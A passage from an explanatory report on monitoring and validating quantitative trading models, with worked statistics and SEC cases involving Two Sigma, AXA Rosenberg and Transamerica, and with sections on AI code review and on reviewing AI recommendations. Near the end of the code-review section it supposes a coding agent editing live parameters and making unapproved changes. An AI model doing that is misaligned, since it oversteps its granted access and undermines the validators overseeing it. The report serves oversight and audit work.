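Sanderink acknowledges that the principle isn't new, but tests it. A trained error predictor estimated how wrong the main model would be on each item, and Sanderink averaged these estimates over a batch. The score was the chance that a randomly chosen bad batch would have a higher average than a randomly chosen good one, where 0.5 is guessing. For batches of 10,000 images, some of them corrupted, the score was 0.955. It fell to exactly 0.5 when Sanderink changed the labels and left the images alone. For batches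 made up of one day's shares, it was about 0.55.

In real markets, the relationship between a model's inputs and the outcome it predicts rarely changes without the inputs changing too. A crisis that breaks a model usually also raises volatility, so an input monitor will catch some failures. But an overseer can't treat the absence of alerts as evidence that the model still works.

### How long returns take to reveal a failure

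The results layer doesn't have this limit, but it is slow. Suppose the fund's true Sharpe ratio was 1.0 and has fallen. Over T years, the standard error of the measured ratio is again about 1 ÷ √T. The validator wants at most a 5% chance of condemning a sound model (a one-sided test) and an 80% chance of catching a broken one. The first requirement takes 1.645 standard errors and the second 0.842, so the fall has to equal 2.487 standard errors. Solving for T gives

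years needed = (1.645 + 0.842)² ÷ (fall in Sharpe ratio)² ≈ 6.2 ÷ (fall)²

| Fall in Sharpe ratio | 80% chance of catching it | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 to 0 | 8 months | 11 months |
| 1.0 to 0 | 6.2 years | 8.6 years |
| 1.0 to 0.5 | 25 years | 34 years |

If the fund's model lost all its skill tomorrow, the validator would need about six years to show it from returns. She would declare failure if the measured ratio for those years was below 0.34. Meanwhile, the fund would spend about $124 million on trading and borrowing costs and earn nothing for them. After one year, the same kind of test would detect the loss of skill only 26% of the time. Funds with a ratio of 3.0, which usually trade very quickly, could detect it much sooner.

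A better test wouldn't shorten the wait. *Certified Alpha Capacity* (Bonacorsi, 2026) studies the reverse problem of showing that a new signal works, which involves the same arithmetic. It proves that, for steady bell-curve returns, no test of the returns can reach the chosen error rates by a fixed date with less evidence than the formula requires.

The formula relies on the generous assumptions that returns are independent from one month to the next, that volatility is constant, and that the record is checked only once. *Testing Sharpe ratio* (2019) shows that correlation between successive returns changes how much data a test needs. If each month's return has a correlation of 0.1 with the last, the test needs about 7.6 years of data instead of 6.2.

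It also assumes that the validator knows the old ratio was 1.0, when she only has an estimate from a back-test. If the back-test covers five years, the estimate has a standard error of 0.447, which no amount of live data can reduce. Even after a century of live trading, her test would detect a fall from 1.0 to 0 at most 72% of the time. She would do better to ask whether the model makes money now, regardless of the back-test result.

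The last assumption is that she starts counting from the day the model fails, but nobody knows which day that is. If the fund has five good years at 1.0 followed by three years with no skill, its average over all eight years is still about 0.63.

Watching drawdowns instead can also mislead, because managers and investors both tend to underestimate how deep and long a sound strategy's drawdowns can be, according to *You are in a drawdown. When should you start worrying?* (2017).

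### Cumulative sums

A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, deals with the unknown starting date. *Practical properties of the CUSUM process* (2025) credits Ewan Page with introducing it for detecting changes as data arrive. For a fund it keeps a running total of disappointments:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + expected return − actual return − k)

The allowance k stops small shortfalls from adding up, and the overseer raises an alarm when S passes a threshold h. S can't go below zero, so good years can't offset a later failure and hide it.

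The fund's expected return is 0.83% a month above the risk-free rate. To detect a fall to zero, the validator sets k at half that, 0.42%. If S is zero and the fund loses 1%, S becomes 0.83 + 1 − 0.42 = 1.41%. If the fund then gains 3%, the sum is negative, so S returns to zero.

The choice of k matters a great deal. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) gives half a standard deviation as a common setting. For the fund that is 1.44% a month, more than its expected return. A model with no skill left would fall short by only 0.83% a month on average, which is less than k, so the sum would keep returning to zero.

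With k at 0.42%, a standard approximation gives these average waiting times for monthly returns that follow a bell curve:

| Threshold h, in monthly standard deviations | False alarm while the ratio is still 1.0 | Alarm if it falls to 0.5 | Alarm if it falls to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 years | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
| 5 | 6.3 years | 3.2 years | 1.9 years |
| 8 | 20.9 years | 7.0 years | 3.4 years |

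The CUSUM cuts the wait from 6.2 years to 1.9, but much of that gain comes from accepting more false alarms. With a threshold of 5, a sound model has a better than even chance of setting off the alarm within 6.2 years, compared with 5% for the single test. Halved skill is also hard to distinguish from bad luck at any threshold. Still, the CUSUM is probably the best simple test of returns the fund can run, provided everyone treats an alarm as a reason to investigate.

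Investors use it on human managers too. Morgan Stanley's *When Good Managers Stumble* (2025) describes a version that adds tests of stock-picking and comparisons with similar funds. The firm notes that no independent third party has evaluated its approach.

### Why 1,000 shares are not 1,000 observations

The validator could try to learn faster by scoring the forecasts themselves, using the monthly rank correlation between the forecasts and the returns of all 1,000 shares. If every share were an independent test, luck would move the correlation by about 0.032 either way. By the same arithmetic as before, she would then need less than four months to detect that a model with a true correlation of 0.04 had lost its skill.

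But shares aren't independent. Forecasts that go wrong for one oil company tend to go wrong for all of them. The variance of an average of N numbers, each with variance σ² and with an average correlation of ρ between them, is

σ² × [1/N + (1 − 1/N) × ρ]

If ρ is only 0.01, the noise in the monthly correlation rises from 0.032 to 0.105, and the wait grows from under four months to three and a half years. Covering 2,000 shares would reduce the noise only to 0.102, because the part that depends on ρ doesn't shrink as N grows. Sanderink uses this formula to show why covering more shares can't fix a noisy monitor.

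Forecast periods also overlap. One-month forecasts made on Monday and Tuesday cover the same days except for one at each end, so a year's 252 daily scores contain only about 12 independent results. Sanderink's 2,218 trading days, with 20-day forecasts, contain about 111 independent results.

### How detectors have done on market data

Sanderink's simulation is the most detailed recent test of all three layers on shares. Its monitor combined an average of past rank correlations, a measure of input and prediction drift (including the PSI), and a measure of disagreement between two separately trained models. The monitor scored 0.721 at separating good days from bad, where 0.5 is guessing. A rule based on the VIX, an index of expected market volatility, scored 0.449 and raised false alarms in three profitable periods. Past results alone scored 0.715, so the input and prediction layers added almost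 nothing.

Even the score of 0.721 overstates the monitor's performance, because it covers days whose 20-day outcomes were already complete, and the monitor is largely an average of those same outcomes. For forecasts made on the day itself, before the outcomes were known, the score was 0.523. Trading with the monitor and a cap on uncertain positions lowered the Sharpe ratio from 2.73 to 1.88 and reduced the worst crisis drawdown only from 7.4% to 6.7%.

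A CUSUM did better at finding the start of a bad period. Sanderink fed it the rank correlation five days into each 20-day forecast instead of waiting for the full 20. For the breaks the study defined, it raised the alarm a median of 25 trading days before the slower average of past results did. This lead is useful, but the result comes from one simulated strategy on a narrow set of shares.

Other detectors are hard to judge on financial data because nobody knows exactly when a market changed. *ProteuS* (Suárez-Cetrulo, Cervantes and Quintana, 2025) therefore generates artificial price series from models of four real exchange-traded funds, switching between the models at known times. Some switches took 100 time steps and others 1,000. Even in this controlled setting, the four market states overlapped considerably. The paper provides data for testing detectors but leaves the testing to later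 work.

When the dates of past changes are known, an overseer can measure how well a drift detector finds them. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) lists three common measures: the average time between false alarms, the average delay before a detection, and the share of changes missed. According to the paper, no earlier work offered a principled way to calculate them on real data. A fund that buys a drift detector should ask the vendor for all three, since a detector can be tuned to improve one at the expense of the others.

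### Too many alarms

Drift tests add to the false alarms from the nightly data checks. If the fund expanded to 300 inputs and tested each one nightly at the 1% level, it would get an average of three false alarms a night, or 756 a year. If the tests were independent, only about one night in 20 would pass without a false alarm.

The fund could cut false alarms to about one a year by ignoring anything less than 4.2 standard deviations from normal, but it would then miss a real shift of three standard deviations on 88% of nights. If the shift lasts, the fund can improve its chance of catching it by adding up evidence over several days, as the CUSUM does.

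In practice the inputs move together, so false alarms come in clusters, with none for a week and then 40 on the day the market falls. Tests on successive days also share most of their data, so the usual corrections for repeated testing don't fit. *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026), which is about monitoring patients, instead sets its thresholds by simulation to limit the chance of any false alarm within a moving window. A fund could do the same by replaying calm past years through its monitor and raising the thresholds until its staff can handle the number of alarms.

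Each remaining alarm needs someone who can work out the cause. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) describes an online shop whose monitor reports a sudden fall in visits from younger customers. The same alarm could have three causes, each needing a different response. If the shop is running a marketing campaign for older shoppers, the engineer should wait. If a rival's sale has changed how customers behave, the shop needs a new model. If a data file is broken, it needs repair. The fund's engineer has similar choices when the pump maker's trading volume jumps, and she is likely to choose badly if it is her fortieth alarm of the night.

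### Retraining too often

Retraining on recent data may not be enough for a model to keep up with the market. Sanderink's model was retrained every month and still failed in 2021 and 2024. Each retraining added only one month to a history that went back years, so the model changed very little. The importance rankings of its inputs in the early and late versions had a correlation of 0.976. Dropping old data would make the model adapt faster, but it would also fit more noise because it would have fewer independent outcomes to learn from.

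Frequent retraining can also hide gradual drift. Suppose the distribution in the PSI example moves from five equal bins to 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30% in ten equal monthly steps. If the fund retrains monthly and compares each month's data with the previous month's, the PSI never rises above 0.002. Measured against the original training data, it reaches 0.135. The fund should therefore compare new data with a fixed reference as well as a moving one.

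Continuous retraining also makes the validator's approval meaningless. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026) argue in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* that periodic validation assumes a model behaves the same way between reviews. If the model were retrained monthly, the 6.2 years of returns needed to detect a dead model would come from 74 different versions. An undetected error in a data file could also enter the model through retraining, and correcting the file would then not be enough to fix the model.

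The problem is worse when a system rewrites its own instructions. In the asset-allocation system that Ang and colleagues describe, one agent compares past forecasts with realised returns and then changes the other agents' code and prompts. If it did this every few months, each change would be based on a record far too short to show whether poor forecasts came from a bad method or from chance.

A sensible compromise is to retrain on a fixed schedule and keep running the old version without trading on it. Comparing two similar portfolios takes less time than judging one. If their returns have a correlation of 0.9, the difference between them has a volatility of only 4.5%. The fund could then detect a gap of 0.5 in Sharpe ratio in about five years instead of 25. Five years is still too long to wait before every change, so most decisions to retrain will rest on judgement and on tests with past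 data.

### When a vendor changes the language model

A vendor may also change a model the fund relies on without the fund asking. Suppose the fund uses an outside company's language model to rate headlines as good, bad or neutral for a share, and the vendor updates that model overnight. The ranking model learned from the old ratings and now receives different ones. Aldridge and Krawciw describe a hypothetical hedge fund where such an update changes the strategy's returns, but no alert goes off because the data feed, the language model and the portfolio software are all working.

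The usual drift checks are poorly suited to detecting changes between model versions. If the new version reclassifies 30 good headlines as bad and 30 bad ones as good, the total in each category stays the same and the PSI doesn't change, even though the fund's assessments of 60 companies have changed.

A better check is to send the same 500 old headlines to the vendor's model every night. A language model's answers vary from call to call, so perhaps ten ratings will change on a typical night. If 60 change, the vendor has almost certainly altered something, even if it announced nothing. The test costs little, and the fund can run it before trading, without waiting for share prices to move.

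The test can't show whether the new version is better or worse. A new back-test might not settle that either, because the new version's training data may cover the test period. The validator can avoid some of these problems by asking for a contract that fixes a dated version and requires the vendor to give notice before withdrawing it. The fund should also store the version's name and the rating with every forecast, because once the vendor has withdrawn a model, nobody can run it again to find out why the fund bought the pump maker.

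## Finding coding errors and unapproved changes

The fund's own staff can also change a model without telling the validator, by editing a line of code or a number in a settings file. A problem could take years to show up in returns, so someone has to inspect the software itself. The SEC has brought cases against three managers whose models ran with errors or unapproved changes for between 21 months and more than two years, even though all three had checks of some kind.

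### Unapproved changes at Two Sigma

Two Sigma, a New York hedge-fund manager, kept the parameters of some trading models in a database that many employees could edit. Staff warned in March 2019 that someone could use it to change a live model without approval. According to the SEC's January 2025 settlement with the firm, Two Sigma took until August 2023 to deal with the problem.

Starting in November 2021, a modeller at Two Sigma altered 14 live models. The firm's approval process had worked as designed, but it covered only the original versions, which were no longer running. According to the SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), the changes made his models largely copy the forecasts of other Two Sigma models, while he told the firm that their forecasts were unique. In *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities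 And Wire Fraud*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York also alleges that he tested models on data that misrepresented how they would perform after release. His pay for 2022 was about $23 million.

If one model secretly copies another, the firm's risk rises even though neither model has an obvious fault. Suppose the fictional fund splits its money equally between two models, each with 10% volatility. The fund's volatility is 7.1% if the models' returns are unrelated, but 10% if one copies the other, which is 41% more risk than its managers planned.

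An alarm based on Two Sigma's total losses would not have detected the changes, because they made money across the whole firm. Some of its funds gained more than $400 million from the changes, while others lost about $165 million, which the firm repaid. The West Side Spirit's *UES Finance Executive, Now a Fugitive, Indicted for Massive Hedge Fund Fraud* (2025) reports that the funds that gained included some in which Two Sigma's own employees invest.

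In 2022 Two Sigma introduced a process for staff to record parameter changes on tickets, but nobody had to review them. The tickets could help an investigator reconstruct what happened, but they couldn't prevent an unapproved change. The firm found the unapproved changes when it began monitoring the parameter database itself. City News Service, a Shanghai outlet, reports instead that managers noticed unusually high correlations between models in the summer of 2023. The SEC's account is better sourced, though both signs could have appeared at about the same time.

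Two Sigma paid $90 million in penalties. In September 2025 prosecutors charged the modeller, Jian Wu, with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering, and the SEC sued him separately. Prosecutors described him as a fugitive. No arrest or trial has come to light since, and the charges are still allegations. In a December 2023 court filing quoted by ThinkAdvisor (2025), Wu blamed any losses on the firm's "abysmally weak controls" and said researchers commonly changed their own models without approval. If that is true, the firm's failure to review changes looks worse, though it would not excuse deceiving the firm about his models.

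### Comparing the live model with the approved one

The fund could have caught this kind of change on the first night. When the validator approves a model, she stores a copy of its code and parameters where the developers can't edit it. Software calculates a fingerprint of the copy, a short string of characters that changes if even one digit in the files changes. Every evening, before the model runs, a program compares the fingerprint of the live files with that of the approved copy. If they differ, the fund trades on the approved version or stops trading until someone explains the difference.

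This comparison, called reconciliation, requires someone to keep the list of approved versions up to date, but it needs no judgement about whether a change is sensible. If the fund retrains its model monthly, the validator has to either approve each new set of parameters or approve the retraining program and check that the parameters came only from that program. Reconciliation also misses any error that was already in the model when the validator approved it.

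Access limits reduce the number of mismatches to investigate. Too many people at Two Sigma could change the models. With limits in place, developers can propose a change, but another person has to release it, and neither should be able to edit the list of approved fingerprints. Even a company of eight can do this if the person who releases changes isn't paid according to the model's results. Many more people should be able to read the code than edit it, but at AXA Rosenberg too few could look at the models. Quantitative managers often isolate their models from compliance and risk staff to protect trade secrets, according to a statement by Robert Khuzami, then the SEC's enforcement director, quoted in Finextra's report on the case.

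A shadow copy can catch changes that reconciliation may miss. Each night, the fund runs the approved version of the model on a separate computer with the same data, but doesn't trade on its forecasts. The live model and the copy should give the same forecasts for all 1,000 shares, apart from rounding. If the pump maker's forecast is 0.6% in one and 0.4% in the other, something has changed, perhaps a software library that the live computer updated automatically. The copy needs its own stored parameters, because an unapproved change to parameters in a shared database would affect both versions and their forecasts would still match.

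A firm with many models can also benefit from comparing their forecasts with one another. Fourteen models make 91 pairs, and a program can calculate the correlation for each pair every night. If a modeller mixes his own forecasts half and half with those of an unrelated model, the correlation with that model rises from zero to about 0.71. The firm has to run this check on live forecasts, because a model that was original when it was approved may not be original a month later.

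### A missing conversion at AXA Rosenberg

AXA Rosenberg, an investment manager, used a computer model to choose shares largely without human involvement. One part forecast returns, another estimated risk, and an optimiser combined the two into a portfolio. In April 2007 the firm introduced a new risk model. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011), two programmers wrote most of the code connecting it to the optimiser. Some parts of the risk model sent decimals and others sent percentages, and the programmers failed to convert the decimals.

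The mistake affected common factor risks, which many shares have in common, such as exposure to one industry or country. Suppose the fictional fund's volatility consists of 8% from these risks and 6% from events at single companies. Independent risks add as squares, so the total is √(8² + 6²) = 10%. If the risk model sends the 8% as 0.08 and the optimiser reads it as 0.08%, the calculated total is only 6.0%. An optimiser set to reach 10% would then enlarge every position by two-thirds, and the fund's real volatility would be 16.7%. It would probably also bet heavily on single industries, such as oil or banking, because doing so would seem to add almost no risk.

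AXA Rosenberg tested the new risk model and ran simulations before using it, but the simulations didn't reveal the error, and no independent reviewer checked the programmers' code. A simulated portfolio can look reasonable even when part of the risk calculation is missing, particularly if nobody has written down what a correct portfolio should contain. A more direct test is to double the estimated risk of oil shares and run the optimiser again. If the new portfolio doesn't hold fewer oil shares, the optimiser isn't using the risk estimate correctly.

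Comparing forecast risk with actual risk can also expose this kind of error, and takes much less time than judging returns. Over three months of daily trading, the measured volatility of a fund whose true volatility is 10% would usually fall between 8.2% and 11.8% if returns follow a bell curve, so a measured 16.7% would stand out. But AXA Rosenberg's error began shortly before the financial crisis, when volatility rose sharply almost everywhere, so a risk officer could easily have blamed the market. Calculating the portfolio's risk again with a separately written model avoids this problem, because both calculations use the same night's data.

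This second calculation is an example of independent re-implementation, in which a person who hasn't seen the original code rewrites the program from the model's written description. The validator runs both versions on the same inputs and investigates every difference larger than rounding. A comparison like this exposed the error at AXA Rosenberg, though by accident. In June 2009 an employee preparing another new risk model compared it with the existing one, noticed unexpected results and traced them to the missing conversion. The error had been there for more than two years.

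Re-implementation catches mistakes in turning a description into code, but not mistakes in the description itself. If the description specifies accounts from the wrong date, both programmers will use them and their results will agree. Some differences will have causes other than mistakes, as they can between back-testing packages. Rewriting the whole model could take months, so the fund might start with the code that joins data files and the code that connects the forecasts and risk estimates to the optimiser, where units and dates are easy to confuse.

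Managers who buy signals from others have at least as much reason to recalculate them. Daly and Maleva-Otto, lawyers at Schulte Roth & Zabel, describe the F-Squared case in *SEC Action Brings Lessons For Quantitative Fund Managers* (2018). F-Squared advertised a back-test as its strategy's seven-year record, and a calculation error inflated the results by about 350%. The SEC later penalised several managers who had advertised the record without checking it enough.

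### An error that staff hid

The employee who found AXA Rosenberg's error wanted to fix it immediately. He told Barr Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder and chairman, who had written the original model and owned or controlled 21% of the firm. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011), Rosenberg told the staff who knew about the error to keep quiet and not to fix it until the next version of the risk model was ready. When the employee asked whether the chief investment officer should know, Rosenberg said no.

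Clients were already complaining about poor returns and large bets on single industries, so a team in London had begun testing the model. The team was discussing its findings with the employee who knew about the error. By August 2009 it was close to finding the error, and in early September some of the research staff admitted it. That month the investment committee approved a change that corrected the US portfolios, but some of its members didn't know it was a correction. The error remained in the other portfolios until late October or early November.

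The firm meanwhile gave clients other explanations. In July it told one client that market volatility had caused the underperformance, though the error was part of the cause. In August it told another, a mutual fund client, that the common factor risk controls were working. In October a director asked Rosenberg about the model's poor results, and he replied that he was "not aware of significant" mistakes. The chief executive learned of the error in late November, when an employee felt compelled to tell him. Clients learned of it on 15 April 2010, nearly ten months after it was discovered and two weeks after the firm told SEC examiners.

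AXA Rosenberg's policy required staff to report any control failure that caused an actual loss of $25,000, or a potential loss of $100,000, to the chief executive, the chief investment officer or the chief lawyer. The coding error cost clients $216.8 million and affected 608 of 1,421 portfolios. But to follow the policy, staff had to disobey the chairman, who was also the leading expert on the model. The people who knew enough to give the "effective challenge" that bank supervisors want worked under the man they would have had to challenge.

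A report about a serious error should therefore go to someone who doesn't answer to the model's owner. At the fictional fund, it could go to the chief compliance officer and one outside director on the day someone finds the error. A reporting threshold of $100,000 is a quarter of the fund's expected gain on an average day, so few errors that matter would fall below it. The report should include a rough estimate of the cost, made by rerunning past portfolios with the error corrected. AXA Rosenberg made only rudimentary estimates at the time. Under the settlement, it had to create an anonymous channel for reporting problems to a global compliance committee, and the head of its research centre had to report to the chief executive.

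The firm repaid clients and paid a $25 million penalty. Rosenberg paid $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the industry. Neither he nor the firm admitted or denied the findings. The SEC (2012) reported that it had taken no action against a senior executive who had argued for telling the chief executive and later cooperated with the investigation. It said the two enforcement actions were the first to arise from errors in a quantitative investment model.

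Pittman (2017), in *Quantitative Investment Models, Errors, and the Federal Securities Laws*, disputes the SEC's reasoning. He argues that models are research, and that mistakes in them are as inevitable as mistakes in an analyst's notes. On this view, correcting a model is an investment decision, and managers shouldn't have to disclose most errors or compensate clients for them automatically. Pittman previously worked at a law firm that had represented AXA Rosenberg, but he has a point about small errors, because clients couldn't use letters about every bug. His argument doesn't excuse a manager who tells a client that a risk control works after learning that it doesn't.

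### Models sold before anyone tested them

In 2010 an investment adviser in the Transamerica group asked a junior analyst to build models for mutual funds and other products. The analyst had an MBA but no experience managing portfolios or formal training in modelling. By 2011 the adviser had identified risks in using such models, and its parent company had a policy that required testing. The adviser launched the products anyway and marketed them as "emotionless" and driven by models (SEC Actions, *Untested, Error Ridden Models Yield $97 Million SEC Settlement*, 2018).

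Someone inside the firm objected that it hadn't tested the first model, so the adviser arranged a review by colleagues, who found several glaring errors. The adviser corrected those but did no further testing. An internal audit in 2011 reported that the firm had no formal controls on model development and didn't regularly arrange independent validation. Two senior employees agreed to deal with the audit's findings, but the firm had no written validation policy until July 2013. When it tested the models that summer, it found more than 50 errors. Daly and Maleva-Otto list incorrect calculations, inconsistent formulas and whole numbers where the model needed percentages.

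The review should have made the adviser more worried about the errors that remained. Software engineers have a way of estimating these, borrowed from counting wild animals, which uses two reviewers who work separately:

estimated total errors = (errors found by A × errors found by B) ÷ errors found by both

If reviewer A finds 20 errors, reviewer B finds 15, and ten appear on both lists, the estimated total is 30. Together they have found 25, so about five remain. The formula assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all errors are equally easy to find. Subtle errors are harder to find, so more than five probably remain. Even so, the estimate gives a validator a better basis for deciding whether to keep looking than the fact that the developers have fixed every error on the list.

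The adviser would have struggled to find a second reviewer who knew the models well. According to the audit, the backup staff didn't know enough to improve, validate or repair them if the analyst was away. Drawing on the audit, the law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2018) recommends independent validation before launch and periodically afterwards, approval and documentation of every change, and trained staff who can take over from the main developer.

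A written policy still depends on someone enforcing it, and the parent company's policy had already failed. The nightly fingerprint check can help with enforcement too. If the trading system accepts only models on the validator's approved list, a product launched before validation has no model to trade with. The sales team can still press her to approve a model early, but they can't go ahead without her.

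When the adviser found the errors, it stopped using one model without telling the board or investors. The products' documents were changed to say that the managers "may" use a model. In 2018 the four Transamerica companies agreed to pay $97.6 million, without admitting or denying the findings. About $93.1 million reached investors, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Aegon USA Investment Management, LLC, et al* (2022). The adviser's former chief investment officer, who had agreed to fix the problems the audit found, paid a $65,000 penalty.

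### What AI code review adds

Language models that read and write code reduce the work needed for several of these checks. They can review every change before release, write tests, and produce a second implementation from a written description. They would probably help most with errors like the one at AXA Rosenberg, where one file produced decimals and another expected percentages. Each file can be correct by itself, so a person who reviews only one sees nothing wrong. An AI reviewer can read both files and follow a number from one to the other. The same kind of check could have caught Transamerica's confusion of whole numbers and percentages.

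It would have done much less at Two Sigma, where the changes were to numbers in a database. A new parameter value can be valid, and a reviewer that sees only the code would never see it. After June 2009, several people at AXA Rosenberg knew exactly what was wrong, so detection was not the problem there.

Using the same language model to write and review code can give false confidence, because the writer and reviewer may share blind spots. Suppose that A and B in the estimate above are two runs of one model, and that they find 14 of the same errors instead of ten. The estimated total falls from 30 to about 21, and the two lists together already contain 21 errors, so the review seems complete even though both runs may have missed the same kind of mistake. The fund can reduce this problem by using a different language model as the reviewer, and by giving whoever rewrites the program the description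 of the investment model but not the original code.

False alarms take up staff time, as they do in data checks. Suppose developers make 1,000 changes a year and 20 contain a serious error. If an AI reviewer catches 16 of the 20 but also flags a tenth of the sound changes, it raises 114 alarms, of which 98 are false. An engineer who finds nothing wrong about six times out of seven may start dismissing the alarms, including the 16 correct ones.

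Scores on general programming tests are a poor guide to how well a reviewer checks investment code, where a wrong formula can still produce a plausible forecast. The fund can measure this by planting known errors in a copy of its own code, such as a missing conversion, a date shifted by one quarter or a reversed sign. If the reviewer finds 40 of 50 errors, its true detection rate for errors of that kind is probably between 67% and 89%. The fund should repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the language model, and should also run the reviewer on clean code to count false alarms.

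A coding agent that can repair errors needs the same access limits as a developer. If it can edit live parameters, it can make an unapproved change faster than a person could, perhaps while trying to correct something else. The fund should let it propose a repair and test it on the shadow copy, but the validator should decide whether the new version goes on the approved list.

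## Reviewing individual recommendations

A model with clean data and approved code will still recommend some bad trades. On an ordinary evening the fund's portfolio manager can look closely at about ten of the 200 proposed orders. For each one she has the ranking model's forecast and a research note that a language model drafted. Tonight one of the orders is to buy more of the pump maker. If she approves it because the note makes sense, she will catch only badly argued notes, so to catch a well-argued mistake she needs information from another source.

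### How to review one recommendation

The reviewer should write down her own view before she reads the AI's recommendation. One line is enough, such as "will probably lag the average over the next month, 60% sure". Otherwise the recommendation will influence her view, and she won't know by how much.

Seeing an AI's recommendation can strongly influence a reviewer's decision. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, asked 72 experts connected with MIT Solve, which funds social enterprises, and 156 students or recent graduates to pass or reject entries to an MIT Solve health competition. Between them they judged 48 entries, with a 2.5-minute countdown for each. They agreed with the verdict of GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, 54% of the time when they worked alone and 73% of the time when they could see the verdict. When GPT-4 recommended rejection, agreement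 rose from 38% to about 60%. The experts responded to the AI much as the students did.

Writing a view first also keeps the portfolio manager in practice. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) warns that people stay competent to oversee AI by doing the work that AI now does.

Next she checks the sources. Suppose the note makes 40 factual claims and two are wrong. Checking ten at random gives her a 44% chance of finding at least one error, and checking 20 gives her a 76% chance. She does better to start with the claims that would change her decision if false. If the note says that the pump maker's orders rose 12% while its debt fell, she opens the company's filing and confirms that both figures appear there for the right quarter. She also reads the rest of the page, because the note may have left out that one customer placed a third of those orders. A summary from the same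 language model is a poor substitute for the filing because it may repeat the mistake.

People can easily skip checking the recommendation itself when they are given an explanation. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), experts helped design and evaluate a tool that plans nurses' shifts. Eye tracking showed that when the tool explained its advice, users looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were supposed to be judging. Users said they valued the explanations, but they did not accept significantly more advice or feel more confident in their decisions.

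Finally, she records her first view, the model's recommendation, what she checked, her decision and the reason for it. The reason should be specific enough for someone to prove it wrong, such as "the order figure includes a contract that the customer cancelled on Tuesday" rather than "uncomfortable with the valuation".

The fund can use these records to find out whether her judgment helps. The useful cases are those where her first view and the model's forecast pointed in opposite directions, because exactly one of them was right. If she is right in 55% of these cases, the fund needs about 620 of them to distinguish her record from chance, with the same error rates as in the tests of returns. At two disagreements an evening, that takes about 15 months, and longer in practice because shares bought on the same day tend to do badly together.

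### Same facts, different wording

A language model's recommendation can depend on how someone asks for it. The analyst who requests the pump maker's note might attach the same accounts but ask either "Is this share attractive?" or "Why is this share attractive?" A paired-prompt test measures this effect. The validator writes two requests that contain the same facts about the company but differ in one respect, such as the tone of the question, the order of the facts, or a remark that the fund already owns the share, and then compares the recommendations.

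A single comparison of two wordings proves little, because the same prompt can produce different answers. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, sent one prompt 100 times to each of two OpenAI models, asking for a pension portfolio spread over eleven products. GPT-4 Turbo gave its most common portfolio 32 times and GPT-4o 16 times. These are models from 2024, and a small change in one product's weight counted as a new portfolio, so a recommendation to buy or sell a single stock would probably vary less. Even so, the validator has to know how much answers to the same prompt normally vary before she attributes a difference to the wording.

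She can handle this by testing many companies at once. Suppose she sends both wordings for 100 companies and the recommendation changes for 14 of them. When the request mentions that the fund already owns the share, 12 go from "hold" to "buy" and two go from "buy" to "hold". If changes in either direction were equally likely, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 1.3%. She can reasonably conclude that the model favours whatever the fund already holds, and she can correct this by removing that remark from every request.

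The portfolio manager can use a simpler version on a single order. She asks the model for the strongest case for buying the pump maker and then, in a new session, the strongest case for selling it. She looks for facts that appear in only one of the two notes and checks them in the filing. She doesn't try to pick the more convincing note, since the model will write a fluent case for either side.

The validator should also run the opposite test, changing a fact that ought to matter and keeping the wording the same. If she triples the pump maker's debt in the accounts and the note still recommends buying in much the same terms, the model is giving debt little weight. Neither test can reveal a model that is consistently wrong. A language model that consistently misreads how pump makers book revenue will give the same bad answer to every wording.

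A different model may not share the misunderstanding. Choi and colleagues gave two models the same information, and the models' recommended portfolios had expected yearly returns 3.1 percentage points apart because GPT-4 Turbo chose much riskier products. A reviewer can't tell from the disagreement which model is right, but she can see that the recommendation depends on the model as well as the information.

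### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias may lead a reviewer to act on a wrong recommendation, or to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. The better the machine usually performs, the easier it is to stop paying attention. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua in which professional recruiters screened CVs worse because they trusted a high-performing AI too much.

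The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people rely less on an algorithm than on human judgment even when the algorithm is more accurate. One cause is that they forgive an algorithm's mistakes less readily than a person's. Yang and colleagues list doctors, judges and supply-chain workers among the professionals who often discount AI advice. But the evidence is mixed. According to Choi and colleagues, other studies found that people prefer algorithmic advice, or that they resist it less when they keep some control over the final decision.

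People's preference for an adviser is also a poor guide to how much that adviser influences them. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment with 572 members of the public, recruited online. About a quarter served as human advisers. The rest talked to ChatGPT, a human adviser or nobody, then decided how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity. They preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed how they split the money.

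To see which tendency a reviewer has, the fund must count what she does with good and bad recommendations separately. Suppose she reviews 100 recommendations to buy or not to buy, of which 80 are right:

| Reviewer | Good advice followed | Bad advice rejected | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80 |
| Trusts too much | 79 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 81 |
| Trusts too little | 60 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 70 |
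| Checks well | 76 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 86 |

The last two reviewers reject the same number of bad recommendations. If the fund counted only the errors they caught, it would rate them equally, even though one of them does worse than a reviewer who approved everything would.

The fund's reviewers face a harder problem than this table suggests, because stock forecasts are rarely right 80% of the time. If the ranking model's forecasts have a correlation of 0.04 with later returns, and both follow a bell curve, the model correctly predicts whether a share will beat the average only 51.3% of the time. A portfolio manager who watches the outcomes will see a sound model be wrong almost half the time, which makes algorithm aversion likely. She should therefore reject a recommendation because a fact is wrong or missing, and give little weight to whether the last three purchases lost money.

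### Bankers with the final say

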